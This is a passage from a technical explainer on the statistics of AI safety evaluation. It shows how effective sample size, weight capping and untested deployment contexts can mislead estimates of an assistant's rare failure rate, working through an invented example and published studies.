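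There is still a good argument for the weights-only version. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, accept that ignoring the outcome "may introduce a substantial error" but find the formula useful when there are many quantities to estimate. A developer who counts harmful answers, deleted files and false claims in the same runs would need a separate failure-specific figure for each. Developers can also calculate the weights-only version from the traffic shares and test shares before running any tests. That makes it a reasonable first check on a test plan, but a value of 1,330 doesn't mean that a particular failure rate is well estimated.

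### Three more things the formula leaves out

The effective sample size compares an evaluation with direct sampling, which may itself estimate a rare failure rate poorly. Elvira and colleagues show this with a proposal identical to the target, so every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is n under both the formula and Kong's definition. As the event whose probability they estimate becomes more extreme, the relative error grows without limit while the effective sample size stays at n. In the invented example, 1,330 real draws from deployment traffic would contain 1.2 failures on average, and 145 draws would contain 0.13.

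Missing traffic doesn't affect the formula either, because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the result unchanged. If sessions with attached files made up half of deployment traffic instead of 2%, and the other three contexts shrank in proportion, the effective sample size would still be 1,330.

The effective sample size also depends on which runs the evaluator drew. About 37% of 1,000-run evaluations contain no long session. Their weights are all 0.83 or 1.00, so their effective sample size is about 992. A single long session would lower it to about 133. The diagnostic therefore looks best in the evaluations that miss the context with the most failures. A developer who knows the shares p and q can avoid this by computing the effective sample size from them, which gives 133 whether or not a long session was drawn.

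### Counting effective failures

To bring the outcome back, Elvira and colleagues propose multiplying each weight by the size of the outcome before applying the formula. With outcomes of 0 and 1, only the failed runs remain:

effective failures = (Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ² yᵢ

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity and calls it the event effective sample size. If no run fails, the formula is zero divided by zero, and the paper sets the result to 0. Unlike a standard error of zero, this value can't be mistaken for perfect precision. The effective sample size computed from the weights alone would still be 1,330.

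The event version counts failures, not runs. Dividing it by the failure rate converts it into runs. With the true rates, 10,000 test runs are worth about 0.135 effective failures, and 0.135 / 0.00093 is the 145 found above. But the developer has to use the failures that actually occurred:

| Failures in the evaluation | Effective failures | Converted into runs | From the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
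| None | 0 | undefined | 1,330 |
| One short chat and one coding run | 1.98 | 10,800 | 1,330 |
| One long session and one coding run | 1.03 | 127 | 1,330 |

The second row represents the most common kind of evaluation, in which only short chats or coding runs fail. The failure-specific figure is about 75 times too high, which would make the weighted runs worth more than the same number of real uses. The weights-only figure has its own faults, but it at least reflects the large weights of the long sessions.

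The event version of effective sample size can't do better because it contains the same information as the standard error, which fails in the same evaluations. For rare failures, the standard error divided by the estimate is about 1 / √(effective failures). With 1.98 effective failures, this is 0.71, which matches the ratio of the standard error (0.00013) to the estimate (0.00018) up to rounding.

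### Effective failures in weighted ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues' method estimates the probability that a language model gives a rare bad answer to a fixed prompt. It uses the original model to generate many answers in parallel, pausing at set points. At each pause it sorts the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to end badly. It copies answers in sparse groups and discards some in crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that count as failures. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped, although poor grouping makes it noisy.

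They tested the method on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, giving every method a budget of 1,024 samples. One competitor was the approach of Angell and colleagues, which samples from an altered model. Another, twisted sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), also learns a proposal. Both spent 768 of their samples on learning the proposal and 256 on the estimate. Reference rates came from 10,000 direct samples. With equal weights the event effective sample size is simply the number of failures, so it is easy to add what 1,024 direct samples would have been expected to provide:

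| Type of request | Reference rate | Direct sampling (expected) | Weighted ensemble | Altered model | Twisted SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 26.5 | 5.88 | 5.92 | 3.85 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.0379 | 38.8 | 6.01 | 4.73 | 2.21 |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 2.6 | 1.59 | 1.00 | 0 |

By this measure, plain sampling would have been more informative than any of the three methods on these requests. The methods are meant for rarer failures, and failures at rates of 0.25% to 4% are common enough to find directly. In another experiment, on toxic stories written by a small model, the failure rate was about one in 80,000, so 14,336 direct samples would yield only 0.2 failures on average.

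In the illegal goods row, twisted SMC found no failures in any of five repeats and estimated a rate of zero, against a reference of 0.0025. The event effective sample size was 0, which correctly shows that no failures support the estimate. Liu and colleagues also report how often each method's estimate was exactly zero. For the toxic stories, this happened in 10.9% of repeats for the altered model and 12.5% for twisted SMC, even though almost half of the samples from each were failures on average.

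The toxic story results suggest that a large event effective sample size doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. The altered model had 747 effective failures, which implies a relative error of about 4%, but Liu and colleagues give its estimate as 0.0000167 plus or minus 0.0000372, a spread more than twice the estimate. However, the same table lists 4,085 effective failures for a randomly grouped version of their method, although only 0.1% of its 14,336 samples were failures. An event effective sample size can't exceed the number of failures, so that entry must use a different definition, and others, including the 747, may as well.

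Effective failures also depend on how an evaluator defines failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the samples they already had. With the original cut-off, the altered model's estimate was within 3.2% of the reference rate. With the lowest cut-off, it was 58% too low because the model's samples seldom included the milder stories that now counted as toxic. The error of one version of the weighted ensemble fell from 3.7% to 1.2%. That version had sampled from the original model throughout, so its samples still included milder toxic stories.

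### Other checks on the weights

Evaluators often report three other diagnostics alongside the effective sample size. All three were built for settings with many informative draws and work poorly when only two or three runs have failed.

The simplest check is the largest weight's share of the total. In the example, this is only 80 / 9,800, or 0.8%, over all runs, but the share among failed runs is more relevant. That share is 99% when one long session and one coding run fail, which is a clear warning. However, it is always 100% when only one run fails, whatever its weight, and at least 50% when two fail. A rule that no failure may supply more than a fifth of the estimate would therefore reject every evaluation with one to four failures, even if all the weights were equal.

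The tail index describes how quickly very large weights become rare, and a value below 2 indicates infinite variance. For a chosen k, Hill's estimator divides each of the k largest weights by the next largest weight, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of the average. The ten largest weights in the example are all 80 and the next is 1.00, so k = 10 gives an index of 0.23, an extremely heavy tail. Setting k = 300 gives 6.9, a light tail. Setting k = 9 gives infinity, because the tenth weight is also 80 and every logarithm is zero. The actual variance is finite, since no weight exceeds 80. With two failures, there is just one ratio to average.

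Vehtari and colleagues fit a smooth curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the largest weights and report k-hat, an estimate of its shape parameter k. Larger values of k mean heavier tails, and the variance is finite when k is below 0.5. In their simulations, estimates remained useful up to a k-hat of about 0.7, and they recommend a warning above that. For n runs, the fit uses the smaller of n/5 and 3√n weights, so 10,000 runs give 300.

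In the example, those 300 weights would be ten copies of 80 and 290 copies of 1.00, and no smooth curve describes two separate values. In theory, the weights still pass the test easily. *Yes, but Did It Work? (2018)*, a paper on checking approximate Bayesian methods, notes that a k below zero means the weights have an upper limit. Weights from a finite table of contexts always have one, so their variance is finite, but the developer's estimate still has a standard deviation 2.7 times the true rate.

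Vehtari and colleagues found that k-hat can warn about problems that, in theory, disappear with enough draws. For one pair of distributions it was 0.64 with 100 draws and −0.28 with many more, because a small sample reaches only the part of the tail that has not yet levelled off. This warning helps when weights grow gradually, but in the example they jump straight from 1 to 80, so an evaluation without long sessions has no large weights from which to infer a tail.

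They also recommend a k-hat for the quantity of interest, based on the weight times the outcome. For an outcome that can be zero, they use w × √(1 + y²) instead. With failures coded as 1, this multiplies a failed run's weight by 1.41 and leaves the other weights unchanged. With only two failures among 10,000 runs, the outcome-specific k-hat is almost identical to the ordinary one.

An evaluator could instead fit the curve to the failed runs only, but n/5 then gives less than one point for two or three failures, and two points for ten. To steady small samples, Vehtari and colleagues pull the shape estimate towards 0.5, as if they had ten extra observations with that value. With two points, a raw shape of 1.5, for which even the mean doesn't exist, becomes (2 × 1.5 + 10 × 0.5) / 12, or 0.67, which is below the warning level.

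### High effective sample size, chance-level rankings

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used logged responses from one configuration of a language model to estimate how good other configurations would be, and tested whether repairing the weights also repairs the estimate. The study reweighted responses, not contexts, and measured average quality, not rare failures.

The researchers took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and collected responses from five configurations. The base was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The others were a copy of the base with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a configuration that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-5 scored every response, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. They also had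 a much cheaper model score the responses, and calibrated its scores against a sample of GPT-5's.

They weighted each response from the base configuration by its probability under the other configuration divided by its probability under the base. To stabilise these weights, they replaced them with smoother ones that depended on the cheap judge's score.

| Configuration | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Tail index, raw | Tail index, stabilised |
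|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the base | 26.2% | 99.0% | 1.08 | above 10 |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 0.56 | above 10 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 0.32 | above 10 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 0.13 | above 10 |

The problem was solved according to both diagnostics, but ranking the configurations by the stabilised estimates put only 47.1% of pairs in the right order, against 50% for guessing. That figure is an average over 1,250 runs with different sample sizes, proportions of GPT-5 scores and random seeds. Generating new responses from each configuration and scoring them with the calibrated judge gave the right order for up to 94.4% of pairs, so the configurations were distinguishable.

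Stabilising did reduce the typical error in a configuration's score, from 0.160 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, in a comparison that left out the unhelpful configuration. Nearly constant weights could explain both results. An effective sample size of 95.4% means that the standard deviation of the weights is only about 22% of their mean. The estimates for every configuration would then be close to the base's average score. Such estimates would have small errors for configurations about as good as the base, but would be useless for ranking them.

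Landesberg and Narayan offer two other explanations, which they say they can't cleanly separate. One is that their probabilities were unreliable. The copy of the base should have had equal weights and an effective sample size of 100%, but its raw figure was 26.2%. The other is that the base rarely produced the kinds of response typical of the other configurations. Stabilising should have helped the rankings more if unreliable probabilities were the only problem, and poor coverage alone would not have affected the copy.

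### A lower bound on the standard error

Their coverage argument leads to a formula that is more useful for rare failures than the effective sample size. Take any region of the deployment distribution, such as one context. Let α be its share of deployment traffic and β its share of the test runs. Then

standard error ≥ [σ × α / √(βn)] × √(1 + χ²)

Here σ is the smallest standard deviation of an outcome anywhere in the region, and χ² measures how much the distributions of test and deployment runs differ within it. The developer has only about βn runs to estimate the region's average outcome, so the estimate has a standard error of at least σ / √(βn). The region makes up a share α of the traffic, so this error is multiplied by α in the overall estimate.

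For the long sessions, α is 0.08, β is 0.001 and n is 10,000, which leaves ten runs. A failure rate of 0.01 gives σ = √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995. By assumption, long sessions are the same in test and deployment, so χ² is zero. The bound is

0.0995 × 0.08 / √10 ≈ 0.0025

This is almost exactly the standard deviation of the whole weighted estimate, because the long sessions account for nearly all of its variance. An effective sample size of 1,330 would give a standard error of about 0.0008, a third of the true value.

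The bound still depends on a failure rate, but the developer can try a range of rates before running any tests. If long sessions fail once in 1,000, ten of them give a standard error of at least 0.0008. If they fail once in ten, the standard error is at least 0.0076. Over most of this range, ten long sessions won't be enough to show that the overall rate is below 0.001.

The bound is a floor on the standard error only when the weights equal the true ratios of the two distributions. Smaller weights can bring the standard error below it, but they bias the estimate. Landesberg and Narayan's claim that stabilising cannot overcome this floor therefore holds only for the true ratios.

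They also compute target-typicality coverage to decide whether logged responses are usable. This is the share of the base's responses that fall inside a region containing the most typical 90% of a configuration's responses. They advise against relying on reweighting when coverage is below 70%, a threshold they chose for detecting quality differences of about 0.02 with 5,000 prompts. Coverage was 79.6% for the copy of the base and between 19.0% and 49.4% for the other three configurations.

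Concentrating on typical responses makes sense for average quality, but rare failures may lie outside the typical region. In the invented example, short chats and coding help make up exactly 90% of deployment traffic and 99.9% of the test runs, so an equivalent check on contexts would pass easily. However, 86% of the deployment failures in the tested contexts would be outside the region the check examined.

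## Capping large weights and the bias it adds

When a few runs carry very large weights, the most common repair is to make those weights smaller. Weight trimming replaces every weight above a chosen cap M by the cap:

trimmed weight = min(w, M)

Each failure can then add at most M/n to the estimate. In the invented example, a cap of 10 reduces the amount a failed long tool-using session adds from 0.008 to 0.001. Short chats and coding runs keep their weights of 0.83 and 1.00.

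Terms vary between fields. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls capping "truncation" and uses "trimming" for dropping observations with extreme weights. Dropping the long sessions would give a failure rate for a different mix of traffic, whereas capping keeps them in the estimate at a reduced weight.

### Ways to set the cap

A developer can choose a maximum weight, such as 10, before testing. Epidemiologists, who weight patients by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received, sometimes set a minimum probability instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues credit this method to Cole and Hernán's *Constructing Inverse Probability Weights for Marginal Structural Models* (2008). If the minimum is 0.05, a patient with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 20 instead of 100.

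Another option is to cap at a percentile of the weights. A 99th-percentile cap lowers the largest 1% of weights to the next value down. In the example, only 0.1% of runs are long sessions, so the 99th percentile is the weight of a coding run. The cap lowers each long session's weight from 80 to 1.00, which almost undoes the reweighting.

*Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) lets the cap grow with the number of runs, n. The capped estimate converges to the true value if the cap keeps rising but more slowly than n, and Ionides recommends √n as a good general choice when the weights average about 1. With 1,000 runs the cap is 32. With 10,000 runs it is 100, which is above every weight in the example, so capping changes nothing. The rule is less suited to rare failures. A failed run with its weight at the cap adds 1/√n to the estimate, or 0.01 for 10,000 runs. That is a small error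 in an average close to 1, but it is eleven times the failure rate the developer wants to measure.

Survey statisticians usually also spread the removed weight over the other respondents to keep the total the same. *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys* (Potter and Zheng, 2015) describes a rule from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests US school pupils. No squared weight may exceed ten times the average squared weight. The statistician lowers any weight that does, raises the others to restore the total, and repeats the check until every weight passes. In the example, the first pass gives a cap of 8.5 and the last a cap of 3.1. Another rule sets the cap at the median weight plus four or five times the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In the example, using five times the range gives a cap of 1.7.

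### The direction and size of the bias

Consider a context whose weight is above the cap. Without a cap, it contributes p(c) × r(c) to the expected estimate. With the cap, it contributes q(c) × M × r(c). Adding up the differences gives the bias:

bias = −Σ [p(c) − M q(c)] × r(c), summed over the contexts with w(c) > M

Each bracket is positive because p/q is larger than M in these contexts, and a failure rate can't be negative, so the cap can only lower the expected estimate. Any bias therefore makes failures look rarer than they are. The cap also can't raise any individual estimate, because it never increases the contribution of a failed run. Ionides derives the same formula for general distributions, where the bias can go either way because outcomes can be negative.

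With a cap of 10, only the long sessions lose weight. The bias is −(0.08 − 0.01) × 0.01 = −0.0007, which lowers the expected estimate from 0.00093 to 0.00023. The size of the bias grows with the failure rate in the capped context. If long sessions failed 10% of the time, the true rate would be 0.0081 and the expected capped estimate 0.0011, a bias of −0.007.

Spreading the removed weight recovers very little of this. It moves 7% of the traffic from long sessions to short chats and coding runs, which fail about 0.00014 of the time, so it adds only 0.00001 to the estimate. Using capped weights in both the numerator and the denominator of the self-normalised estimate, as Ionides recommends, has nearly the same effect and gives an expected value of about 0.00025. Spreading can also make the estimate too high, but only if the heavily weighted contexts fail less often than the rest. For example,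 if long sessions never failed, the true rate would be 0.00013 and the estimate with spreading would be 0.00014. Developers tend to worry about the opposite case, where the heavily weighted contexts fail more often.

### Why the usual measures favour the cap

Statisticians often judge an estimate by its mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. Its square root is on the same scale as the failure rate. With a cap of 10, the long sessions' share of the variance shrinks by a factor of 64, because their squared weight falls from 6,400 to 100. The standard deviation of the estimate for 10,000 runs falls from 0.0025 to 0.00033, so

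root mean squared error = √(0.0007² + 0.00033²) ≈ 0.0008

That is about a third of the uncapped value. The effective sample size computed from the weights rises from 1,330 to about 9,000. Both measures improve even though the expected estimate is only a quarter of the true value.

| Cap | Expected estimate | Root mean squared error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or √n | 0.00093 | 0.0025 | 1,330 |
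| 10 | 0.00023 | 0.0008 | 9,000 |
| NAEP rule, with spreading (3.1) | 0.00017 | 0.0008 | 9,900 |
| Median plus five ranges, with spreading (1.7) | 0.00016 | 0.0008 | 9,900 |
| 99th percentile (1.00) | 0.00014 | 0.0008 | 9,900 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.0009 | undefined |

The last row shows the extreme case, a cap of zero. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) points out that this cap always gives an estimate of zero, so its root mean squared error here is the true rate, 0.00093. The correctly weighted estimate from 10,000 tests has an error almost three times as large, even though reporting zero requires no testing.

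This happens because squared error penalizes a miss of 0.0007 equally in either direction. An estimate can't be too low by more than 0.00093, but one long-session failure makes the uncapped estimate too high by about 0.007. Lowering every estimate avoids the occasional large overestimate but produces a moderate underestimate nearly every time.

The cap with the lowest mean squared error has a simple form in this example. Let k be the expected number of long-session failures in the evaluation. Minimising the squared bias plus the variance gives

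best cap = 80 × k / (1 + k)

For 10,000 runs, k is 0.1, the best cap is 7.3, and the expected estimate is 0.0002. For a million runs, k is 10 and the best cap rises to 73. Under this criterion, the developer keeps the long sessions' weight only once the evaluation contains enough failures from long sessions. The formula also requires the failure rate in long sessions, which the developer doesn't know.

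### When the trade is acceptable

Capping does less harm when a developer is comparing two versions of a system than when the developer needs the rate itself. If both versions run on the same test mix with the same cap, each estimate is too low by 0.07 times that version's failure rate in long sessions. If the two versions fail equally often in those sessions, the biases cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. The cap also makes the variance about 57 times smaller, so the developer can detect a change in short chats or coding help with about 57 times fewer runs. It reduces false alarms too, because a stray long-session failure makes one of two equally good versions look about nine times worse instead of sixty.

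Ionides makes a similar point about fitting a model to data. A researcher looks for the parameter value that makes the data most probable by computing the probability at many values and picking the one where it is highest. If every computed probability is too low by about the same amount, the highest point stays in the same place, but random error can move it.

Comparing capped estimates can still make the worse version look better. Suppose a new version fails half as often as the old one in short chats and coding help but 30% more often in long sessions. Its true failure rate is about 0.0011, compared with 0.00093 for the old version. With the cap, the expected estimate is 0.00020 for the new version and 0.00023 for the old one. Updates that make an assistant safer in short conversations but less reliable over long tasks are quite plausible, so a developer should compare the long sessions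 separately before trusting the capped difference.

A capped estimate is unsuitable for showing that a failure rate is below a limit, because more testing does not remove the bias. Suppose the developer has to show that the rate is below 0.0005. With 10,000 runs, the capped and uncapped estimates both fall below the limit about 90% of the time, because both depend on whether a long session happens to fail. With a million runs, the uncapped estimate is correctly above the limit in about 97% of evaluations. The estimate with a cap of 10 stays centred on 0.00023, and its standard deviation is only 0.00003, so it practically always falls below the limit and the extra runs make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

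A cap that rises with n avoids this problem in the long run. But Ionides observes that capping changes the result most when the uncapped estimate is unreliable, which is also when the bias is hard to estimate. Ionides suggests treating a large gap between the capped and uncapped estimates as a reason to look for a better proposal distribution.

### Evidence on choosing a cap

The most detailed evidence comes from epidemiology. Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 patients in each of three scenarios. Some patients had an exposure, such as taking a drug, whose true effect the researchers knew. The researchers estimated each patient's probability of exposure from ten characteristics, then used these probabilities to weight the unexposed patients to resemble the exposed ones. They tried capping the weights at each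 percentile from the 99th down to the 50th.

Their results depended on how well the statistical model predicted who was exposed. They used logistic regression without interaction terms, which was correct in the first scenario but left out some real interactions and curved relationships in the other two. In the first scenario, the bias was small and capping barely reduced it. In the second, the best cap was the 95th percentile, which cut the bias from 17.7% of the true effect to 7.8%. In the third, it was the 87th percentile, which cut the bias from 30.3% to 6.5%. Capping at a lower percentile than the best one increased the bias substantially in every scenario. When they estimated the probabilities with boosted decision trees, a more flexible method, no cap helped.

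The formula above assumes correct weights, but capping reduced bias in these simulations because a faulty model had made many of the large weights wrong. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the faulty model rather than to the large weights themselves. Random forests, another flexible method, produced a similar number of large weights and did well without a cap. For an AI developer, this suggests checking where a weight of 80 comes from. If the 8% traffic share is a poor guess, a better estimate of it would fix the problem more directly than a cap. In the example, both shares are correct, so the cap has no error to correct.

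Evidence from surveys is more mixed. The National Center for Education Statistics, which runs NAEP, presumes in *Trimming of School Base Weights* that the reduction in variance more than makes up for the bias. Potter and Zheng tested this kind of assumption with US census data. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 neighbourhoods each, compared four trimming rules on five variables such as household income and the number of unemployed people, and checked the results against the full list of 72,516 neighbourhoods. The bias was consistently below 1%. The mean squared error fell for the three variables that were little correlated with the weights, but trimming could increase it for the variables with stronger correlations.

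They advise evaluating trimming against available or historical data when the data and the weights may be strongly correlated. This advice suits household income but not rare failures. In the invented example, the correlation between a run's weight and whether it fails is only about 0.03, because almost every run succeeds, whatever its weight. By the survey standard, trimming should be safe here, yet a cap of 10 lowers the estimated failure rate by three quarters.

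Ionides also proposes choosing the cap from the runs themselves. The method estimates the mean squared error for every possible cap and picks the lowest. Its estimate of the bias at a cap M is

estimated bias = −(1/n) × Σᵢ (wᵢ − M) yᵢ, summed over the runs with wᵢ > M

Only failed runs contribute to the estimated bias. Nine evaluations out of ten have no long-session failure, and in those the estimated bias of a cap of 10 is zero, although the true bias is −0.0007. If one long session fails, the estimate is −0.007, ten times the true bias.

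To estimate the squared bias, the method squares this figure and subtracts an estimate of its variance. With exactly one failure in the evaluation, the two terms are equal and cancel, whatever the failure's weight. Only the variance of the capped estimate is left, and that is lowest at a cap of zero. Applied to the example, the method gives these results:

| Failures in the evaluation | Uncapped estimate | Cap chosen | Capped estimate |
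|---|---|---|---|
| One run of any kind | 0.00008 to 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| One short chat and one coding run | 0.00018 | 0.46 | 0.00009 |
| One long session and one coding run | 0.0081 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |

About a third of 10,000-run evaluations contain exactly one failure, and another 22% contain none, so more than half would give a rate of zero. In the last row, the developer has observed a long-session failure, but the method reduces its weight from 80 to 1.

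These results are consistent with the evidence Ionides gives for the method, which comes from a problem with two normal distributions and a model of cholera epidemics. Many draws contributed to each estimate in those tests, and the data-driven cap and the √n cap both came close to the best possible cap. A cap that grew only with the fourth root of n left too much bias in large samples.

Many researchers repeat the analysis with several caps and check that the answer stays about the same. In *Association between asthma and juvenile idiopathic arthritis in children*, a study of US children, the odds ratio was 2.10 with the original weights and 2.18 with a cap of 30, while the effective sample size rose from 27,691 to 33,416. The small change in the odds ratio is reassuring in a study of that size, but the same check would mislead the developer of the assistant, because every cap between 1.00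 and 80 gives exactly the same estimate when an evaluation contains no long-session failure.

Reporting results for several caps also raises the question of which one to emphasise. *Estimation of the marginal effect of regular drug use on multiple sclerosis* had weights above 1,000,000, tried caps from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile, and singled out the lowest odds ratio, 6.03, as the most conservative. Choosing the lowest estimate is cautious when claiming that two things are linked, but when claiming that a system is safe, the cautious choice is the highest failure rate.

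There is no agreed way to choose the cap in advance. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, a study of methods for comparing treatments across trials, describes its 95th-percentile cap as "somewhat arbitrary", though it worked well in the simulations. Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, object that arbitrary thresholds leave room for cherry-picking, and Lee and colleagues warn that analysts could use trimming to reach a result they want. The choice of cap can change a conclusion even when analysts don't intend it to. In Bembom and van der Laan's (2008) *Data-adaptive selection of the truncation level for Inverse-Probability-of-Treatment-Weighted estimators*, a data-driven cap made an estimate about 7% more efficient and turned a non-significant finding into a significant one.

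The choice of cap can change the estimate much more when failures are rare. If one long session and one coding run fail, the estimate is about (M + 1) / 10,000, so a developer who picks the cap M after the test can report anything from 0.0002 to 0.0081. Fixing M before the test prevents this but doesn't reduce the bias.

### Reporting a bound

A developer can also show how much the cap might have hidden by reporting bounds instead of a single capped figure. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) did this for a similar problem in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, where they used ad placement records from Microsoft's Bing search engine to predict how changes to the placement system would perform.

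The bound follows from the bias formula. The bias is a sum of removed traffic shares, p(c) − M q(c), each multiplied by a failure rate. Those rates are unknown but must lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

capped value ≤ true rate ≤ capped value + removed traffic share

With a cap of 10, the removed share is 0.08 − 10 × 0.001 = 0.07, so the true rate over the tested contexts lies between 0.00023 and 0.07023. Sessions with attached files could add as much as 0.02 more, since the test contains none.

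The same runs can give both ends of the bound. Counting failures with capped weights gives the lower end, because it treats all the missing weight as successes. A developer who publishes only this figure is therefore making the most favourable assumption available. Counting successes with the same capped weights treats the missing weight as failures instead. The cap then lowers the estimated success rate to about 0.91, so the estimated failure rate is about 0.09, which is the upper end with the attached files included.

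The bound holds however the system behaves in the removed traffic. The developer can calculate the removed share before running any test, since it depends only on p, q and the cap. A report that gives a capped rate of 0.00023 and notes that the cap removed 7% of traffic is much more informative than one that gives only the rate. The capped value is an estimate, so the upper end of the bound also needs an allowance for sampling error.

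For rare failures the bound is usually too wide to use, because a failure rate of one in 1,000 is small compared with almost any share of traffic worth removing. Here the upper end of the bound is 75 times the true rate. To show that the assistant fails less than once in 1,000 uses, the developer would need the removed share to be below 0.001, which requires a cap above 79. The long sessions would then keep almost all their weight, and the estimate would still be unstable. The bound is more useful for an average quality score between 0 and 1, where a range of 0.07 may still be narrow enough to compare two systems.

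The bound is also wide because it counts the long sessions' results only at their reduced weight. It allows for every long session in the removed traffic failing, even if the developer has watched ten of them succeed. The Fay–Feuer interval uses those successes. When no run fails, its upper limit is 0.024 without a cap. With capped weights, the upper limit is 0.003, and adding the removed share raises it to 0.073, about three times the uncapped limit.

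The two upper limits are equal, at about 0.08, with 3,000 runs, of which about three are long sessions. With fewer runs, the capped bound is tighter, because so few long sessions leave almost every failure rate possible. The uncapped interval keeps shrinking as runs are added beyond 3,000. With a million runs, its upper limit would typically be about 0.0015, while the bound with a cap of 10 would still allow a failure rate of 0.07.

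## Deployment contexts that the evaluation set does not contain

A developer can cap a large weight or widen an interval to allow for it, but only in contexts that have a weight. The 2% of the invented assistant's traffic with attached files has no weight, so the variance calculations and the caps left it out.

### Positivity

Positivity compares the two sets of shares. For every context c,

if p(c) > 0, then q(c) > 0

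Long tool-using sessions satisfy this, and sessions with attached files don't.

Many theorems need a stricter version of the positivity condition. Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, require the chance of inclusion to stay above a fixed positive constant, which in effect caps the weights. For the three tested contexts, the cap is 80.

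### Two worlds with the same evaluation data

In the weighted estimate, context c contributes q(c) × w(c) × r(c) on average. If q(c) is zero, this contribution is zero for any finite weight, because weights only rescale observed failures and the evaluation has no runs in context c.

No formula can recover the deployment failure rate from an evaluation set that has no sessions with attached files, because the same evaluation results are consistent with different deployment rates. Suppose these sessions make up 2% of deployment. If they never fail, the deployment failure rate is 0.00093. If they fail 5% of the time and nothing else changes, the rate is 0.00093 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00193.

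The chance of drawing context c in a test run and seeing a failure is q(c) × r(c), and the chance of drawing it and seeing a success is q(c) × (1 − r(c)). For attached files, both chances are zero in either world because q is zero. For the other contexts, q and r are the same in both worlds. Any given set of results is therefore as likely in the 0% world as in the 5% world.

An estimator computes a number from these results and the known shares p and q, so its output has the same distribution in both worlds. The distances from that number to 0.00093 and to 0.00193 add up to at least 0.001, so the estimator's average error must be at least 0.0005 in one of the two worlds. That is more than half of the true rate in the 0% world. This minimum doesn't depend on the number of runs, so even ten million runs wouldn't lower it.

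Statistical tests cannot distinguish the two cases either. A test that raises a false alarm in 5% of evaluations when the failure rate for attached files is 0% will also raise an alarm in exactly 5% of evaluations when that failure rate is 5%. Any failure rate for attached files from 0% to 100% would produce the same data, so without outside information the developer can only bound the deployment rate.

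Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, used the same kind of proof for machine learning. Their learner receives labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled examples from another, and has to predict the labels in the second. A developer with graded test runs and ungraded deployment logs is in a similar position. In one construction, labelled and unlabelled points alternate along a line, so the two distributions can be arbitrarily close without sharing any points. All the labelled points have label 0. The unlabelled points might all be 0 or all be 1, and the learner receives the same data either way, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 1. For any learner and any number of examples, there is therefore a labelling under which it has at least an even chance of mislabelling half or more of the points from the second distribution.

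The assumption that the same context has the same failure rate holds in both cases, and for the attached files, but only because the two distributions share no context that could contradict it. Ungraded logs don't help. A developer with a million logged sessions with attached files, but no record of which ones failed, would know the 2% share very accurately and still know nothing about the failure rate.

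### What the estimates assume about the missing 2%

The formulas return a number anyway, which means that each one fills in a failure rate for the untested traffic. With many runs, the results are:

| Estimate | Long-run value | Failure rate it implies for attached files |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted, counting failures | 0.00093 | 0 |
| Self-normalised | 0.00095 | 0.00095 |
| One minus the weighted success rate | 0.02093 | 1 |

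The self-normalised estimate gives the untested 2% of traffic the average failure rate of the tested traffic, most of which is short chats and coding help. In the 5% world, sessions with attached files fail about 53 times as often as this average, so the estimate is half the true rate. Self-normalising also hides the problem by rescaling the weights from an average of 0.98 to 1, because the shortfall from 1 is the only sign in the weights that traffic is missing.

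*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies the same gap in the logs of systems such as recommenders. A recommender picks an item for each user and records the reward, such as whether the user bought it. Researchers reweight the log to predict how another way of picking items would have done. If the logged system never picked certain items, the weighted estimate is too low by what those items would have added to the average reward. For the assistant, the corresponding error is 0.02 × r, which is zero in the 0% world and 0.001 in the 5% world. The paper attributes the error to bias rather than variance, so capping the weights doesn't help, and the error persists even with unlimited data.

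In one of their experiments, they shifted all rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0, which doesn't change which choices are best. Training on the plain weighted estimate then gave much worse results, because the formula fills in missing rewards with zero, and zero had changed from the worst possible reward to the best. The top and bottom rows of the table above differ for the same reason.

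They also prove that a system chosen by its weighted estimate can fall short of the best one by as much as the range of rewards multiplied by the largest share of any candidate's picks that never occur in the log. With rewards between −1 and 0, a developer with unlimited data could still choose a system worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1 if 60% of the worse system's picks never occurred in the log. For two versions of the assistant, the limit is only 0.02 because 2% of traffic is missing, but that is still about twenty times the failure rates that the developer is comparing.

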